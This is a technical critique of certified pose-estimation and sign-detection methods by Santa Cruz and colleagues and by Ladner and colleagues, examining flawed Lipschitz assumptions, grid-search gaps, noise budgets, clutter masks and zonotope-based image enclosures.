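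Santa Cruz and colleagues attribute the solvers' difficulties with the sign to its symmetry. Three of the twelve ways of matching its corners fit equally well, and the solvers have no basis for choosing among them. The encoder learned only from poses inside the region, where this ambiguity doesn't arise. A fairer comparison would let the solvers discard every candidate outside the region before choosing the best one. The symmetry cannot directly explain the errors of 66 to 82 degrees, because an estimate turned by 120 degrees would normally fall outside the region and count as unresolved. Those errors more likely come from confusing a sign tilted one way with the same sign tilted the other way.

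None of the classical solvers comes with a certified radius, so the detector cannot use their estimates to rule out the rest of the region. The encoder is better here only if Theorem 1 is correct.

### Why the decoder has no useful Lipschitz constant

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the decoder has a finite Lipschitz constant. The following objection, which does not come from the paper, shows that a decoder can satisfy this assumption only if it gives the same image for every pose in a connected region.

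Two different binary images differ in at least one pixel, so the distance between them is at least 1. If the decoder has a Lipschitz constant L, two poses less than 1/L apart produce images less than 1 apart, which must be identical. Any continuous path inside the region can be divided into steps shorter than 1/L. The image stays the same across each step, so any two poses connected by such a path produce the same image.

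The published constant of 1 gives a concrete example of the contradiction. Suppose two neighbouring grid poses have the same orientation and are 50 millimetres apart, and the line between them is divided into 51 equal steps, each just under 1 millimetre. The whole sign stays in view along this line because the region a camera can see is convex. With L = 1 per millimetre, the image cannot change at any step, so the two grid images must be identical. Yet Santa Cruz and colleagues report that all 1.58 million grid images are different. Measuring the poses in metres doesn't remove the contradiction, because the neighbours are then only 0.05 apart and a single step is enough.

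The cause is the jump in the renderer's last layer. In the earlier example of the rectangular sign, 251 pixels went dark at once, which changed the image by a distance of about 16 no matter how small the movement was.

The published numbers also conflict in a way that doesn't involve pixels. According to the proof, moving the camera by a distance D moves the estimate by at most D times the product of the two constants. Consider two grid poses straight in front of the sign, at distances of 550 and 1,500 millimetres. With a product of 0.166, their estimates can be at most 158 millimetres apart, although the true poses are 950 apart. The two errors must therefore add up to at least 792 millimetres, so one of them is at least 396. But the largest error anywhere on the grid was about 375 millimetres, so a product of 0.166 is too small for an encoder this accurate.

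The value δ = 0 has a similar problem. Finding different images at all grid poses does not establish it, because many of the poses between them must still share images. A movement of a hundredth of a millimetre at a distance of one metre shifts the sign by about 0.005 pixels, which usually leaves the image unchanged. This mistake alone would not invalidate the bound, which holds without δ whenever the Lipschitz constants are valid.

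The current version of the paper does not answer the Lipschitz objection. It calls the decoder a quantization operator, a function that sends a continuous range of inputs to separate outputs, and correctly concludes that nearby poses must share images. But the proof still begins by stating that the encoder and decoder are both Lipschitz continuous. The published argument therefore does not prove the bound of 433.68 millimetres, although the bound may still be true, and the test on 20,000 poses found nothing above 339.3 millimetres.

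### A possible repair

The proof can work with a weaker property that allows for jumps. For example, two numbers a distance d apart always have rounded values at most d + 1 apart. If someone proves a similar bound for the decoder,

‖C(ξ) − C(ξ′)‖ ≤ L · d + c, where d = ‖ξ − ξ′‖,

then every other line of the proof of Theorem 1 stays the same. Substituting the new bound gives

error ≤ η(L · L_encoder + 1) + ε + L_encoder · c.

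The repair adds L_encoder · c to the error. A finer grid reduces the first term but not this one.

One way to find L and c is from the sign's geometry. The positions of the projected corners have a Lipschitz constant, although the pixel values do not. If no corner of a convex polygon moves by more than s pixels, only pixels within s of its outline can change. For an outline P pixels long, at most 2(s + 0.71)P + π(s + 0.71)² pixel centres lie that close, where 0.71 is half the diagonal of a pixel, rounded up. The distance between the images is at most the square root of this number. This bound is still above zero when s = 0, and its value there gives the constant c.

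At one metre, the outline of the slow-vehicle sign is about 657 pixels long. With a grid spacing of 50 millimetres, a pose is at most 25 millimetres from the nearest grid pose in each direction. A sideways shift of 25 millimetres moves the corners by about 13 pixels, so at most about 19,000 pixels can change, which gives an image distance of 138. For s = 0, the formula still allows about 930 pixels to change, a distance of about 30.

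The number of millimetres this adds to the position bound depends on the encoder's constant, which is the most its estimate can change per unit of image distance. The measured errors set a lower limit on that constant. For the two poses at 550 and 1,500 millimetres, neither error exceeds about 375 millimetres, so the estimates must be at least 199 millimetres apart. Two images of 640 × 480 pixels are never more than 554 units apart, so the constant is at least 199/554, or about 0.36 millimetres per unit. An image distance of 138 then adds at least 50 millimetres, where the published calculation allows 8. The repaired bound on the position would be about 475 millimetres for this sideways shift alone. Shifts in several directions at once, changes of angle and closer views alter more pixels, and a real encoder's constant is probably well above the minimum. A complete calculation could easily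 exceed the 816 millimetres that a fixed guess achieves.

Other methods avoid the decoder's constant. Santa Cruz and Shoukry described earlier work that divides the possible camera positions into image-invariant regions, within which the picture stays the same. One test per region would cover every pose, but at one metre such a region is only about 2 millimetres wide. Covering the sign's range of sideways and vertical positions alone would take more than 160,000 regions, and changes in distance or angle would add more. Their own system for landing aircraft computed a set of possible states from the image and accepted a trained network's estimate only if it lay inside that set. Otherwise the system returned the centre of the set, so its guarantee did not depend on the network's accuracy. Ladner and colleagues enclose all the images from a box of poses, so no poses between grid points are left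 untested.

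## Deciding whether the sign is in the image

In the detector of Santa Cruz and colleagues, Algorithm 2 lists the images that a set of poses can produce, and Algorithm 3 uses this list to answer "present" or "absent". They claim in Theorem 2 that the detector makes neither false detections nor misses. The proof that there are no false detections is sound apart from a small error at the edge of the pose region, but the proof that there are no misses fails.

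### Searching around the estimate

Algorithm 3 processes a picture in four steps:

1. The encoder estimates the pose from the picture.
2. The detector forms the certified error ball, which consists of all poses in the region within the certified radius r of the estimate.
3. Algorithm 2 places a grid with step h over the ball and renders the target at every grid pose.
4. The detector compares each rendering with the picture. It answers "present" at the first match and "absent" if no rendering matches.

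The encoder returns six numbers for any picture, even one of a tree, so its estimate is no evidence that a sign is there. Given a tree, the detector searches around a meaningless pose, finds no match and returns "absent". If no pose in the region lies within r of the estimate, the detector can return "absent" without rendering anything.

When a rendering matches, Algorithm 3 returns the encoder's estimate as the pose. The grid pose that produced the match would usually be a better choice, because under δ-identifiability it lies within δ of the true pose, while the encoder's estimate may be wrong by as much as r.

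### What a match proves

If a rendering equals the picture and its grid pose lies in the region, then some pose in the region produces the picture. Under Problem 4, that is enough for the detector to answer "present", so the detector makes no false detections.

This argument needs only a correct renderer and a grid that stays inside the region. A badly trained encoder, a wrong radius or a coarse grid changes which poses the detector tries, but cannot produce a false match. An engineer could therefore take candidate poses from any source, such as a classical solver, and a single rendering that matched the picture would prove "present". An answer of "absent" always requires the full search, which a detector in a car would have to run on most frames because most contain no stop sign.

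As printed, Algorithm 2 can test poses outside the pose region. Its grid covers the whole box spanned by the smallest and largest values of each coordinate in the ball, and some corners of that box can lie outside the region, where the edge of the picture may cut off part of the sign. If the camera is at such a pose, the detector can find a match and answer "present" although no pose in the region gives the image. Discarding the grid poses outside the region corrects this.

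### Why the proof does not rule out misses

Suppose the picture is the ideal image from a true pose ξ in the region. Santa Cruz and colleagues argue as follows that the detector must find it:

1. By Theorem 1, ξ lies within r of the estimate and therefore in the ball.
2. The grid contains a pose within h of ξ.
3. The step h is smaller than 1/L, where L is the renderer's Lipschitz constant, so the images from these two poses are less than 1 apart.
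4. Different binary images are at least 1 apart, so the two images are identical and the detector finds a match.

The method fails at step 3, which uses L, because the renderer has no useful Lipschitz constant. On any finished grid, if two neighbouring poses, a distance h apart, give different images, then L must be at least 1/h, which contradicts the condition that h is smaller than 1/L. A finer grid doesn't help, because some neighbouring poses still give different images. The condition can hold only if every pose on the grid gives the same image, in which case a detector would need just one rendering.

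The other steps have smaller weaknesses. The published proof of Theorem 1 fails for the same reason, although a detector that searched the whole region would not need the theorem. The distance to the nearest grid pose can also exceed h, because the centre of a grid cell is about 1.22 grid steps from its corners if all six coordinates count equally. Reducing the grid step by a factor of 1.22 would fix this but would require about 3.4 times as many renderings.

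Santa Cruz and colleagues also argue informally for using a grid. They note that the region divides into classes of poses that share an image, and conclude that a sufficiently fine grid reaches every class. However, some classes can be much thinner than the grid's step, so the grid can miss them.

### An image between two grid poses

The toy camera again has one row of six pixels, but the bar is now 2.1 pixel widths long instead of 2. Its left end may still be anywhere from 0 to 2. The third pixel's centre is at 2.5, so the bar's right end passes it when the left end passes 0.4. The first pixel's centre is at 0.5, so that pixel stays on until the left end passes 0.5. Three pixels are therefore on while the left end is between 0.4 and 0.5.

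| Position of the left end | Image |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 110000 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 111000 |
| above 0.5, up to 1.4 | 011000 |
| above 1.4, up to 1.5 | 011100 |
| above 1.5, up to 2 | 001100 |

Suppose the grid positions are 0.2 apart. Position 0.4 gives 110000 and the next position, 0.6, gives 011000, so no grid position gives 111000. The grid also skips 011100, which occurs between 1.4 and 1.6. If the bar is at 0.45, the detector compares 111000 with the renderings from all 11 grid positions, finds no match and outputs "absent". It misses the bar in this way at 10 percent of the positions in the region.

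A coarser grid with a step of 0.25 finds all five images because it happens to contain 0.5 and 1.5. But no single step is fine enough for every bar. For a bar 2.001 pixel widths long, the range in which three pixels are on is only 0.001 wide.

In one dimension, an engineer can avoid the problem by calculating the four positions where a pixel switches and testing one position in each interval. With more unknowns, the number of cases becomes enormous. *Tight Approximation of Image Matching* (2011) considers affine transformations, which combine shifts, rotations, stretches and shears, between two images of n × n pixels. The number of different ways these transformations can map the pixels grows at most in proportion to n¹⁸, which is about 10⁴⁸ for n = 480. Affine transformations have six unknowns, like a camera pose, but leave out perspective, so this is only a rough guide to the number of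 possible sign images.

For a real sign, exact matching would fail at almost every pose. When the camera moves sideways by 1.9 millimetres at a distance of one metre, the left and right edges of the slow-vehicle sign each cross one pixel centre in each of about 190 rows, so about 380 pixels change, or roughly 200 per millimetre. Most of them change at different camera positions because the sign's long sides slant. A grid with steps of 1 millimetre therefore contains only about one in 200 of the images along this line. A camera a quarter of a millimetre from the nearest grid position takes a picture that differs from the rendering in about 50 pixels.

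### Accepting near matches

The detector can avoid these misses by accepting renderings that differ from the picture in a few pixels. If an engineer proves that every pose in the region has a grid pose whose image differs from its own in at most N pixels, then a detector that searches the whole grid and tolerates N differing pixels never misses. Algorithm 3 already has a tolerance τ, which corresponds to τ² pixels, but Theorem 2 sets it to zero.

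The tolerance causes false detections. In the toy example with a step of 0.2, a tolerance of one pixel is enough to find all five genuine images. But the detector then outputs "present" for 17 of the 64 possible images, including 12 that no bar position can produce, such as 100000, a single bright pixel.

Santa Cruz and colleagues introduce a tolerance for noisy pictures. They acknowledge that the detector then avoids false detections only if every image without the target differs from the renderings by more than the tolerance. This condition fails if any black-and-white image can occur, because changing one pixel of a genuine image usually gives an image that no pose produces.

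The repaired detector can still have a weaker guarantee. It answers "present" for every reachable image and "absent" for every image that differs from all reachable images in more than N pixels. For unreachable images within N pixels of a reachable one, it may give either answer. *Tight Approximation of Image Matching* is a precedent for this kind of repair. For images in which the boundaries between light and dark areas are short enough, similar transformations give similar match scores, so checking a grid of transformations can find an approximately best match.

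The size of N depends on the grid. The formula from the repair of Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on how many pixels can change when the sign's corners move, and the table applies it to a sideways shift of the slow-vehicle sign at one metre. The table also extrapolates the number of poses from the published grid of 1.58 million and assumes the published speed of 287 renderings a second.

| Grid steps | Poses in the region | Time to render them all | Tolerance needed (pixels) |
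|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm and 5° | 1.58 million | 1.5 hours | 19,100 |
| 10 mm and 1° | 25 billion | 2.7 years | 4,500 |
| 1 mm and 0.1° | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 million years | 1,290 |

These tolerances are too low for the whole region, because the other five coordinates also move the corners. Even so, the coarsest grid's tolerance of 19,100 pixels is already too large to be useful. At 1.5 metres the filled sign covers fewer than 14,000 pixels, so a blank picture would differ from the sign's rendering by less than the tolerance, and the detector would output "present". The finest grid in the table allows a much more useful tolerance, but rendering it is infeasible.

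Distant signs are even harder. A stop sign 0.75 metres wide and 30 metres away covers about 147 pixels and has an outline about 44 pixels long. If its corners can be 0.9 pixels from their positions in the nearest rendering, the formula gives a tolerance of about 150 pixels, and the detector again accepts a blank picture. A tighter bound would help, since the formula allows for the worst possible alignment of edges and pixels. For the slow-vehicle sign at one metre, a sideways shift of half a millimetre typically changes about 100 pixels, while the formula allows for 1,290.

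### The cost of searching one image

Santa Cruz and colleagues do not report how long the matching step takes. The following estimate is not theirs, but it uses their figures for the slow-vehicle sign. They set L to 1, so the grid steps must be just under 1 millimetre and 1 degree. The certified radii are 433.68 millimetres and 21.81 degrees. Treating the position and the angles as two separate three-dimensional balls gives

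positions: (4/3)π · 433.68³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁸

orientations: (4/3)π · 21.81³ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁴

renderings: 3.4 × 10⁸ · 4.3 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³.

At 287 renderings a second, searching one picture for the sign takes about 1,600 years. Algorithm 2 as printed covers the boxes around the two balls, which raises the number of renderings to 5.4 × 10¹³ and the time to about 6,000 years. A camera that records 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds per picture, enough for 11 renderings.

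The estimate assumes that the ball lies entirely inside the region. Near an edge, the detector has fewer poses to search. At a corner of a six-dimensional box, only 1/64 of the poses would remain, but rendering them would still take about 26 years.

The encoder saves little of this work. With steps of 1 millimetre and 1 degree, the whole pose region contains about 2.5 × 10¹³ poses, less than twice as many as an uncut ball. Searching the ball is already infeasible, so searching the whole region would be little worse, and the proof would no longer need the encoder or Theorem 1. A better encoder would shrink the ball, but even with radii equal to the present median errors, 57.3 millimetres and 1.72 degrees, the search would need about 17 million renderings, which would take 16 hours.

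### Precomputation and smaller pose regions

The published timings for operation on the road cover only the encoder. In the experiment with clutter, Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the pose region into 27 parts and run the encoder once for each. For the slow-vehicle sign, this takes 4.18 milliseconds when all 27 run together and 17.64 milliseconds when they run one after another. Algorithm 3 chooses which poses to render only after the encoder has processed the picture, although Santa Cruz and colleagues write that the renderer runs offline, before deployment. To render offline, an engineer would have to render the whole region in advance.

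With steps of 1 millimetre and 1 degree, this would take about 2,700 years on one graphics card, or 100 days on 10,000 cards. At one bit per pixel, each image takes up 38,400 bytes, so storing the collection uncompressed would take about a million terabytes.

Exact matching would need only a short fingerprint of each image. A hash function can reduce an image to 16 bytes, which cuts storage to about 400 terabytes. The detector would compute the fingerprint of the camera's picture, look it up in the table and check any match by rendering the stored pose. It would need neither the encoder nor a long search. But ordinary fingerprints of two images that differ in one pixel are unrelated, so this method cannot find near matches and would still miss the sign at almost every pose between grid points.

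A smaller pose region reduces rendering time and storage much more. For the experiment with clutter, Santa Cruz and colleagues used the runway markings and varied only two position coordinates, each over a range of 20 centimetres, and one angle, over a range of 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees). With steps of 1 millimetre and 1 degree, this region contains about 480,000 poses. At the published speed of 32.6 runway images a second, rendering them takes about four hours, and storing them takes about 18 gigabytes. Precomputation is practical at this size, though the detector still needs a tolerance for poses between grid points.

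On a road, the fixed height of the camera and the upright mounting of most signs would narrow some of the ranges. The distance would still have to vary by tens of metres, but the steps could be larger for distant signs. Moving the camera sideways by 50 millimetres shifts a sign at one metre by 27 pixels and a sign at 30 metres by only 0.9 pixels. A grid whose steps grow with distance would therefore need far fewer poses than a uniform one. Its tolerance would still be a problem, because distant signs cover few pixels.

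Ladner and colleagues precompute one enclosing image for each box of poses instead of many individual renderings. When a picture arrives, their method discards each box whose enclosing image does not contain the picture, so one comparison can rule out all the poses in a box.

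## Noise, other objects and occlusion

Exact matching fails if the camera records even one pixel incorrectly. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore use a noise budget to extend their guarantees, first to pictures with a limited number of wrong pixels and then to scenes that contain other objects.

### The noise budget

A picture is within a noise budget of n if it differs from the ideal image in at most n pixels. Santa Cruz and colleagues express this limit as an image distance n̄ = √n, while Ladner and colleagues count the pixels directly. For the slow-vehicle sign, they set the budget at 1 percent of the image (3,072 pixels, or an image distance of about 55).

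The budget is a worst-case limit on the number of wrong pixels, wherever they lie, so it allows a block of 3,072 wrong pixels as well as 3,072 scattered ones. Santa Cruz and colleagues chose this definition because event-camera noise usually has some structure, for example along the edges of the sign. A guarantee that assumed independent errors could fail on such pictures.

There is no proof that real pictures stay within the budget. Ladner and colleagues determined theirs from an experiment with 138 recorded images, and a later picture may contain more noise. Systematic errors also use up the budget. The misalignment of 3 pixels between real and rendered corners can change about 1,140 pixels at a distance of one metre, more than a third of the 3,072-pixel budget. If the renderer fills the sign's interior but the event camera records only its edges, the mismatch far exceeds the budget, because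 the filled outline covers more than 20,000 pixels at that distance.

In the experiment with 138 images, applying basic denoising first reduced the set of possible poses from an average of 5.54 percent of the pose region to 1.17 percent. But denoising can also remove part or all of the sign. With a minimum area of 150 pixels, the step that deletes small patches would remove a whole stop sign at 30 metres, which covers only about 147 pixels.

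### Setting the matching threshold

Wrong pixels shift the encoder's estimate of the pose. In Corollary 1, Santa Cruz and colleagues allow for this by adding L_encoder · n̄ to the error bound of Theorem 1. This is valid because the encoder is an ordinary network with a finite Lipschitz constant, L_encoder. For the slow-vehicle sign, that constant is at least 0.36 millimetres per unit of image distance, so a budget of 3,072 pixels adds at least 20 millimetres to the bound. Algorithm 3 leaves this term out of its search radius, so it could fail to search the true pose in a noisy picture. Adding the term to the radius corrects this.

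The detector also has to accept renderings that differ from the picture. Santa Cruz and colleagues first replace the threshold τ = 0 with τ = n̄, then give the condition τ ≥ L · h + n, where h is the grid step and L is the renderer's Lipschitz constant. The n here is presumably also n̄. If it were the pixel count of 3,072, the threshold would exceed 554, the largest possible distance between two images, and the detector would accept every picture. The condition also depends on L, for which no useful value exists.

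Without noise, a detector that searches the whole grid needs a tolerance of N pixels, the largest number by which an ideal image can differ from its closest rendering. If noise changes at most n pixels, a threshold of n + N differing pixels rules out misses.

Adding image distances instead would also be valid but would roughly double the threshold in a typical case. For n = 3,072 and N = 1,290 (the tolerance for a sideways shift on a grid with 1-millimetre steps), the pixel counts add up to 4,362. The corresponding distances add up to 91.3, which allows about 8,340 differing pixels.

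### Confusing a stop sign with a round sign

A positive threshold rules out false detections only if every image without the target lies beyond it, as Santa Cruz and colleagues acknowledge. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that ordinary road signs can violate this condition.

A round sign differs in outline from an octagonal one of the same width only near the eight corners. If both face the camera and are w pixels wide, their filled images differ in about 0.043 · w² pixels. The detector rejects the round sign only if a noisy picture of it differs from every stop-sign rendering in more than n + N pixels. Since noise can bring the picture up to n pixels closer to a stop sign, the two ideal images have to differ in more than 2n + N pixels.

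The table applies this to signs 0.75 metres wide and the 640 × 480 camera. It assumes N = 0, as if the detector could render every possible pose.

| Distance (m) | Pixels covered by the stop sign | Pixels that differ for a round sign | Largest usable noise budget (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33,137 | 1,721 | 860 |
| 5 | 5,302 | 275 | 137 |
| 10 | 1,325 | 69 | 34 |
| 20 | 331 | 17 | 8 |
| 30 | 147 | 8 | 3 |

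Even at 2 metres, the usable budget is less than a third of the 3,072 pixels from the laboratory experiment. The true limits are slightly lower, because a round sign about 2 percent wider fits the octagon better. Including the sign's border and lettering in the target model would add more differences at short range, but at 30 metres the sign is only 13 pixels wide, so the camera could hardly resolve these details.

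With a budget of 3,072 wrong pixels, the detector also accepts a blank picture if the pose region includes stop signs more than about 6.6 metres away, because these signs cover fewer pixels than the budget. Much of the noise in a real picture lies far from the sign, so a detector that ignored those areas could use a smaller budget. The method that Santa Cruz and colleagues propose for clutter makes this possible.

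### Filtering the picture with masks

Santa Cruz and colleagues treat a cluttered picture as the target's image combined by OR with an image of everything else. They separate the two with Algorithms 4 and 5:

1. Divide the pose region into K cells that do not overlap.
2. Render the target from a grid of poses in each cell and combine the renderings with OR. The result is the cell's mask, which marks every pixel that the target can light from that cell.
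3. When a picture arrives, combine it with each mask using AND. This sets all pixels outside the mask to 0.
4. Run a separate detector on each filtered picture, and let it search only the poses in its own cell.
5. Return all the detections, or "absent" if there are none. The user may add a selection rule, such as keeping only the closest object.

An engineer completes the first two steps before deployment.

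The toy camera with six pixels and a bar two pixels wide illustrates the method. Suppose the image changes at position 0.5, the boundary between two cells.

| Cell | Position of the left end | Possible images | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 | 110000 | 110000 |
| B | above 0.5, up to 2 | 011000, 001100 | 011100 |

A bar at position 1 produces 011000. If clutter lights the last pixel, the camera records 011001, which matches no ideal image. Mask B removes the stray pixel, so detector B recovers 011000 and finds the bar. Mask A leaves 010000, which no bar in cell A can produce, so detector A returns "absent".

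### Keeping the target and excluding other cells

Lemma 1 of the paper states that a mask preserves the target. If the camera is at a pose in a cell and the picture contains only the target, that cell's detector returns "present" for the filtered picture. According to the proof, the mask contains every pixel of the target's image, so filtering leaves the image unchanged. The proof then applies Theorem 2, including its claim of no misses, which the proof of Theorem 2 does not establish.

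The mask can also have gaps, because Algorithm 4 builds it from a grid of poses. At one metre, a sideways step of 50 millimetres moves the target by 27 pixels. A runway stripe only a few pixels wide would leave dark gaps between its renderings at neighbouring poses, and the mask would remove part of a stripe at a pose between them.

Extending every rendered polygon by s pixels on all sides closes the gaps, provided that no projected corner is more than s pixels from its position in the nearest rendering. The mask should then be the union of the extended polygons, without any holes that XOR would cut. Alternatively, the enclosing image that Ladner and colleagues compute for a box of poses could serve as a mask.

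According to Lemma 2, the detector for a cell returns "absent" when the camera's pose lies in a different cell. To prove this, Santa Cruz and colleagues assume a separation condition, which requires that no image from another cell, after filtering with the first cell's mask, matches an image the first cell can produce. This condition is almost the same as the lemma, so the proof gives no independent reason to expect that filtered images from different cells can be told apart.

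The condition normally fails near a boundary between cells. For most poses on the boundary, all sufficiently close poses in both cells give the same image. That image passes unchanged through both masks, so both detectors should return "present". For instance, if the toy boundary were at 1 instead of 0.5, both cells would contain positions that give 011000. An engineer can avoid this in the toy example by moving the boundary to a point where a pixel switches. With six unknowns, the surfaces where pixels switch are curved and differ from pixel to pixel, so the boundaries of box-shaped cells do not generally follow them.

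With exact matching, these overlaps are typically a few thousandths of a millimetre wide for the slow-vehicle sign at one metre. A threshold of 3,072 pixels widens them to about 15 millimetres on either side.

Duplicate detections of one sign are harmless if the car only has to determine whether a sign is present. A system that merged nearby detections could use overlapping cells and would not need Lemma 2.

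### The guarantee for cluttered scenes

Santa Cruz and colleagues combine these results in Theorem 3. They assume that clutter lights at most n pixels within the mask of the cell that contains the true pose. They call this assumption bounded clutter intrusion, and the theorem gives a different guarantee depending on whether n is zero:

- If no clutter enters the mask, the method returns exactly one pose, and its error is within the bound of Theorem 1.
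- If some clutter enters but stays within the budget, the method returns at least one pose. At least one of the returned poses has an error within the bound of Theorem 1 plus L_encoder · n̄.

Both statements depend on Theorems 1 and 2, so the gaps in those theorems' proofs affect them too. Noise and clutter also count toward the same budget. If noise changes 50 pixels and clutter changes 50 others inside the mask, the detector needs a budget of 100.

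The claim of exactly one pose has a further gap, which the paper does not discuss. Clutter could trigger a detector in another cell, because the assumption limits clutter only in the mask of the correct cell and Lemma 2 covers only pictures without clutter.

The two cells in the table give a counterexample. A bar at position 1 produces 011000, and clutter at the first pixel changes this to 111000. Mask B removes the extra pixel and detector B finds the bar, so no clutter has entered the correct mask. But mask A reduces the same picture to 110000, which is the image of a bar in cell A. The method therefore returns two poses, even though these cells satisfy the separation condition. A second stop sign across the road can have the same effect. Santa Cruz and colleagues allow for several objects when they describe the algorithm, but their theorem still guarantees a single pose.

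A larger omission is that Theorem 3 covers only pictures that contain the target. Problem 5, the formal statement of the task in cluttered scenes, also requires the detector to return "absent" when no target is present. The theorem therefore does not rule out false detections.

Filtering can create false detections. If a bright wall fills the toy camera's view, the picture is 111111. Mask A reduces this to 110000, and detector A reports a bar that does not exist. The same thing happens for any target when a cell contains only one possible image, because the mask is then identical to that image.

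### Choosing the size of the cells

Larger cells reduce this danger but let in more clutter. The following estimate uses a stop sign 0.75 metres wide and 10 metres away, which covers 1,325 pixels. Suppose each cell fixes the distance and all three angles and lets the sign's position vary only sideways and vertically.

If each range is 10 centimetres, the sign can move by 5.3 pixels in each direction and the mask covers about 1,780 pixels. A bright wall without a sign fills the mask, so the filtered picture differs from a real sign in only 455 pixels. If each range is 50 centimetres, the mask covers about 4,170 pixels and the difference rises to 2,840 pixels.

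The threshold has to be below 1,325 pixels, or the detector will accept a completely dark picture. With the small cells, any threshold from 455 to 1,324 pixels rejects the dark picture but accepts the bright wall. With the large cells, every threshold that rejects the dark picture also rejects the wall.

But the larger mask also includes the sign's own pole. A pole 6 centimetres wide is 3.2 pixels wide at this distance. When the sign is at the top of its 50-centimetre range, the mask extends about 27 pixels below it and contains about 85 pixels of the pole. A threshold of 85 is enough to accept a round sign, which differs from the stop sign in only 69 pixels. Including the pole in the target model could avoid this problem, but trees, buildings and other signs would remain, and their positions relative to the sign are unknown in advance.

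### The experiment with runway markings

In Experiment 4, Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on real pictures of their model runway. They fixed x at 0 and varied y from 0.8 to 1.0 metres, z from 1.6 to 1.8 metres and one angle from 0.5 to 0.7 radians. They divided this region into 27 cells and built a mask and a detector for each.

The published description leaves the layout of the cells unclear. It gives a spacing of 0.1, which divides each range into two intervals and the region into only eight cells. Three grid points on each axis would give 27 cells, but cells of width 0.1 centred on those points would extend beyond the stated region. The coordinates also cannot follow the paper's projection formula, which in the middle of the region puts the origin of the markings at row 522 of a 480-row image. The coordinates make more sense as the position of a tilted camera in the runway's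 coordinate frame.

The camera recorded 1,320 frames at 25 frames per second, or about 53 seconds of video. Santa Cruz and colleagues show 12 of these frames with the filtered picture, the estimated pose and its error. In these examples, the filter removes the clutter and keeps the markings. This is evidence that masks can work on real event-camera pictures in a small pose region.

The experiment provides much less evidence about detection. Santa Cruz and colleagues do not report the matching threshold or how many of the 1,320 frames produced a miss or a false detection. They also do not describe any recording without the runway, which would be needed to test for false detections. Even a complete count would amount to far fewer than 1,320 independent tests, because neighbouring frames in a 53-second video are so similar.

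The paper reports that the errors in the 12 frames are within the certified bounds, but it gives no separate bounds for Experiment 4. The runway bounds from Experiment 2 are 2,033 millimetres and 31.45 degrees. The region in Experiment 4 measures only 283 millimetres from corner to corner and spans 11.5 degrees, so any estimate inside it, even a random guess, would satisfy the Experiment 2 bounds.

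The published speed of 239 pictures per second exceeds the camera's 25 frames per second, but it covers only the encoder, which takes 4.18 milliseconds to process all 27 cells. It leaves out the comparison with renderings, which is used to decide whether the target is present.

### Objects in front of the sign

Combining images with OR can turn pixels on but never off, so the model can represent a bright object beside or behind the sign, but not a dark branch that hides part of a bright sign. Theorem 3 covers this case only if the hidden pixels count as noise and fit within the noise budget.

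Even a fairly thin branch can exceed a useful budget. A branch 5 centimetres thick that crosses the middle of the stop sign at a distance of 10 metres is 2.7 pixels wide and hides about 107 pixels. A threshold high enough to accept this picture would also accept a round sign. Objects near the camera hide more. A windscreen wiper one centimetre wide, half a metre from the camera, is 10.7 pixels wide in the picture and can hide about 427 pixels, nearly a third of the sign.

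A branch in front of the sign also violates the assumptions of Ladner and colleagues about visibility and edge pixels. Their method checks for lit pixels in the area where each corner should appear, and rejects a set of poses if it finds none. An object that completely covers a corner could therefore make the method reject the true pose.

A detector could allow for small obstacles by ignoring one part of the sign at a time. Suppose an obstacle fits into a block of 10 × 10 pixels and the sign is 40 pixels wide. If nine overlapping windows of 20 × 20 pixels are placed 10 pixels apart, at least one contains the whole block, wherever it is on the sign. For each rendering, the detector makes nine comparisons, leaving out a different window each time, and returns "present" if any of them matches.

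The obstacle has no effect on the comparison that leaves out the window covering it, so the threshold need not allow for the 100 hidden pixels. A round sign still differs from the stop sign in about 50 pixels, because each window hides the equivalent of at most two of the octagon's eight corners. Knowing where the missing pixels are is therefore more useful than knowing only how many there are. A long branch would require long windows in several directions, which would increase the number of comparisons and leave less of the sign to check.

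## Enclosing all images from a range of poses

A grid leaves gaps between its points however fine it is. Ladner and colleagues avoid these gaps by dividing the pose region into boxes. Each box specifies an interval for each of the six pose coordinates. For each box they compute one enclosing image, which marks every pixel that the target could light from any pose in the box. Given a picture, they discard the boxes whose enclosing images do not fit it. The method is meant to estimate the pose of a target that is in view, but the same computation can also detect whether the target is in view.

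### Polynomial zonotopes

To compute with a whole box at once, the method replaces numbers with sets called polynomial zonotopes. Such a set consists of all values that a polynomial takes when each of its variables ranges freely from −1 to 1. An angle θ between 30 and 90 degrees, for instance, is 60 + 30α degrees, where α is one of these variables. As in the earlier example of the sine, the method replaces the sine and cosine of θ with straight lines and adds a term for the largest error:

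sin θ = 0.8061 + 0.2540α + 0.0602β₁

cos θ = 0.4634 − 0.4399α + 0.0374β₂

The variables β₁ and β₂ also range from −1 to 1 and cover the approximation errors. Both formulas contain the same α because both functions depend on the same angle.

This shared variable makes the sets much tighter. Adding the two formulas gives 1.2695 − 0.1859α plus an error of at most 0.0976, so sin θ + cos θ lies between about 0.99 and 1.55. The true range is 1 to 1.41. Separate intervals for the sine and cosine would give a range of 0.48 to 2.06, because the largest sine could occur with the largest cosine.

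Multiplying the formulas produces powers of the variables, such as −0.1117α². An ordinary zonotope allows only multiples of single variables, so it would have to replace this term with another error. A polynomial zonotope keeps the term, so addition and multiplication are both exact.

### From a box of poses to an enclosing image

Algorithm 1 follows the same steps as an ordinary renderer, but with sets instead of numbers:

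1. Enclose the sines and cosines of the three angles.
2. Multiply the three rotation matrices to enclose all the rotations that the box allows.
3. Rotate each corner of the target, add the range of positions and project the result onto the picture. Each corner now has a corner area, which contains all the places where the corner could appear.
4. For each polygon of the target, compute a convex shape that contains all its corner areas.
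5. Mark every pixel that overlaps this shape, and combine the results for all the polygons with OR.

The projection divides by the distance, which again requires an approximation with an error term. The calculation can also include uncertainty about the focal length or the sign's exact dimensions as additional variables.

Step 4 is valid because a convex polygon is the smallest convex shape that contains its corners. Any convex shape that contains all the corner areas must therefore contain the polygon, wherever in those areas its corners lie. To compute such a shape, the algorithm chooses several directions. For each direction, it finds the farthest point that any corner can reach and draws a line through that point at right angles to the direction. The target lies on the near side of every line. Ladner and colleagues used about three directions per corner and found that adding more improved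 the result very little.

Their Proposition 2 states the resulting guarantee. If any pose in a box lights a pixel, the box's enclosing image marks that pixel.

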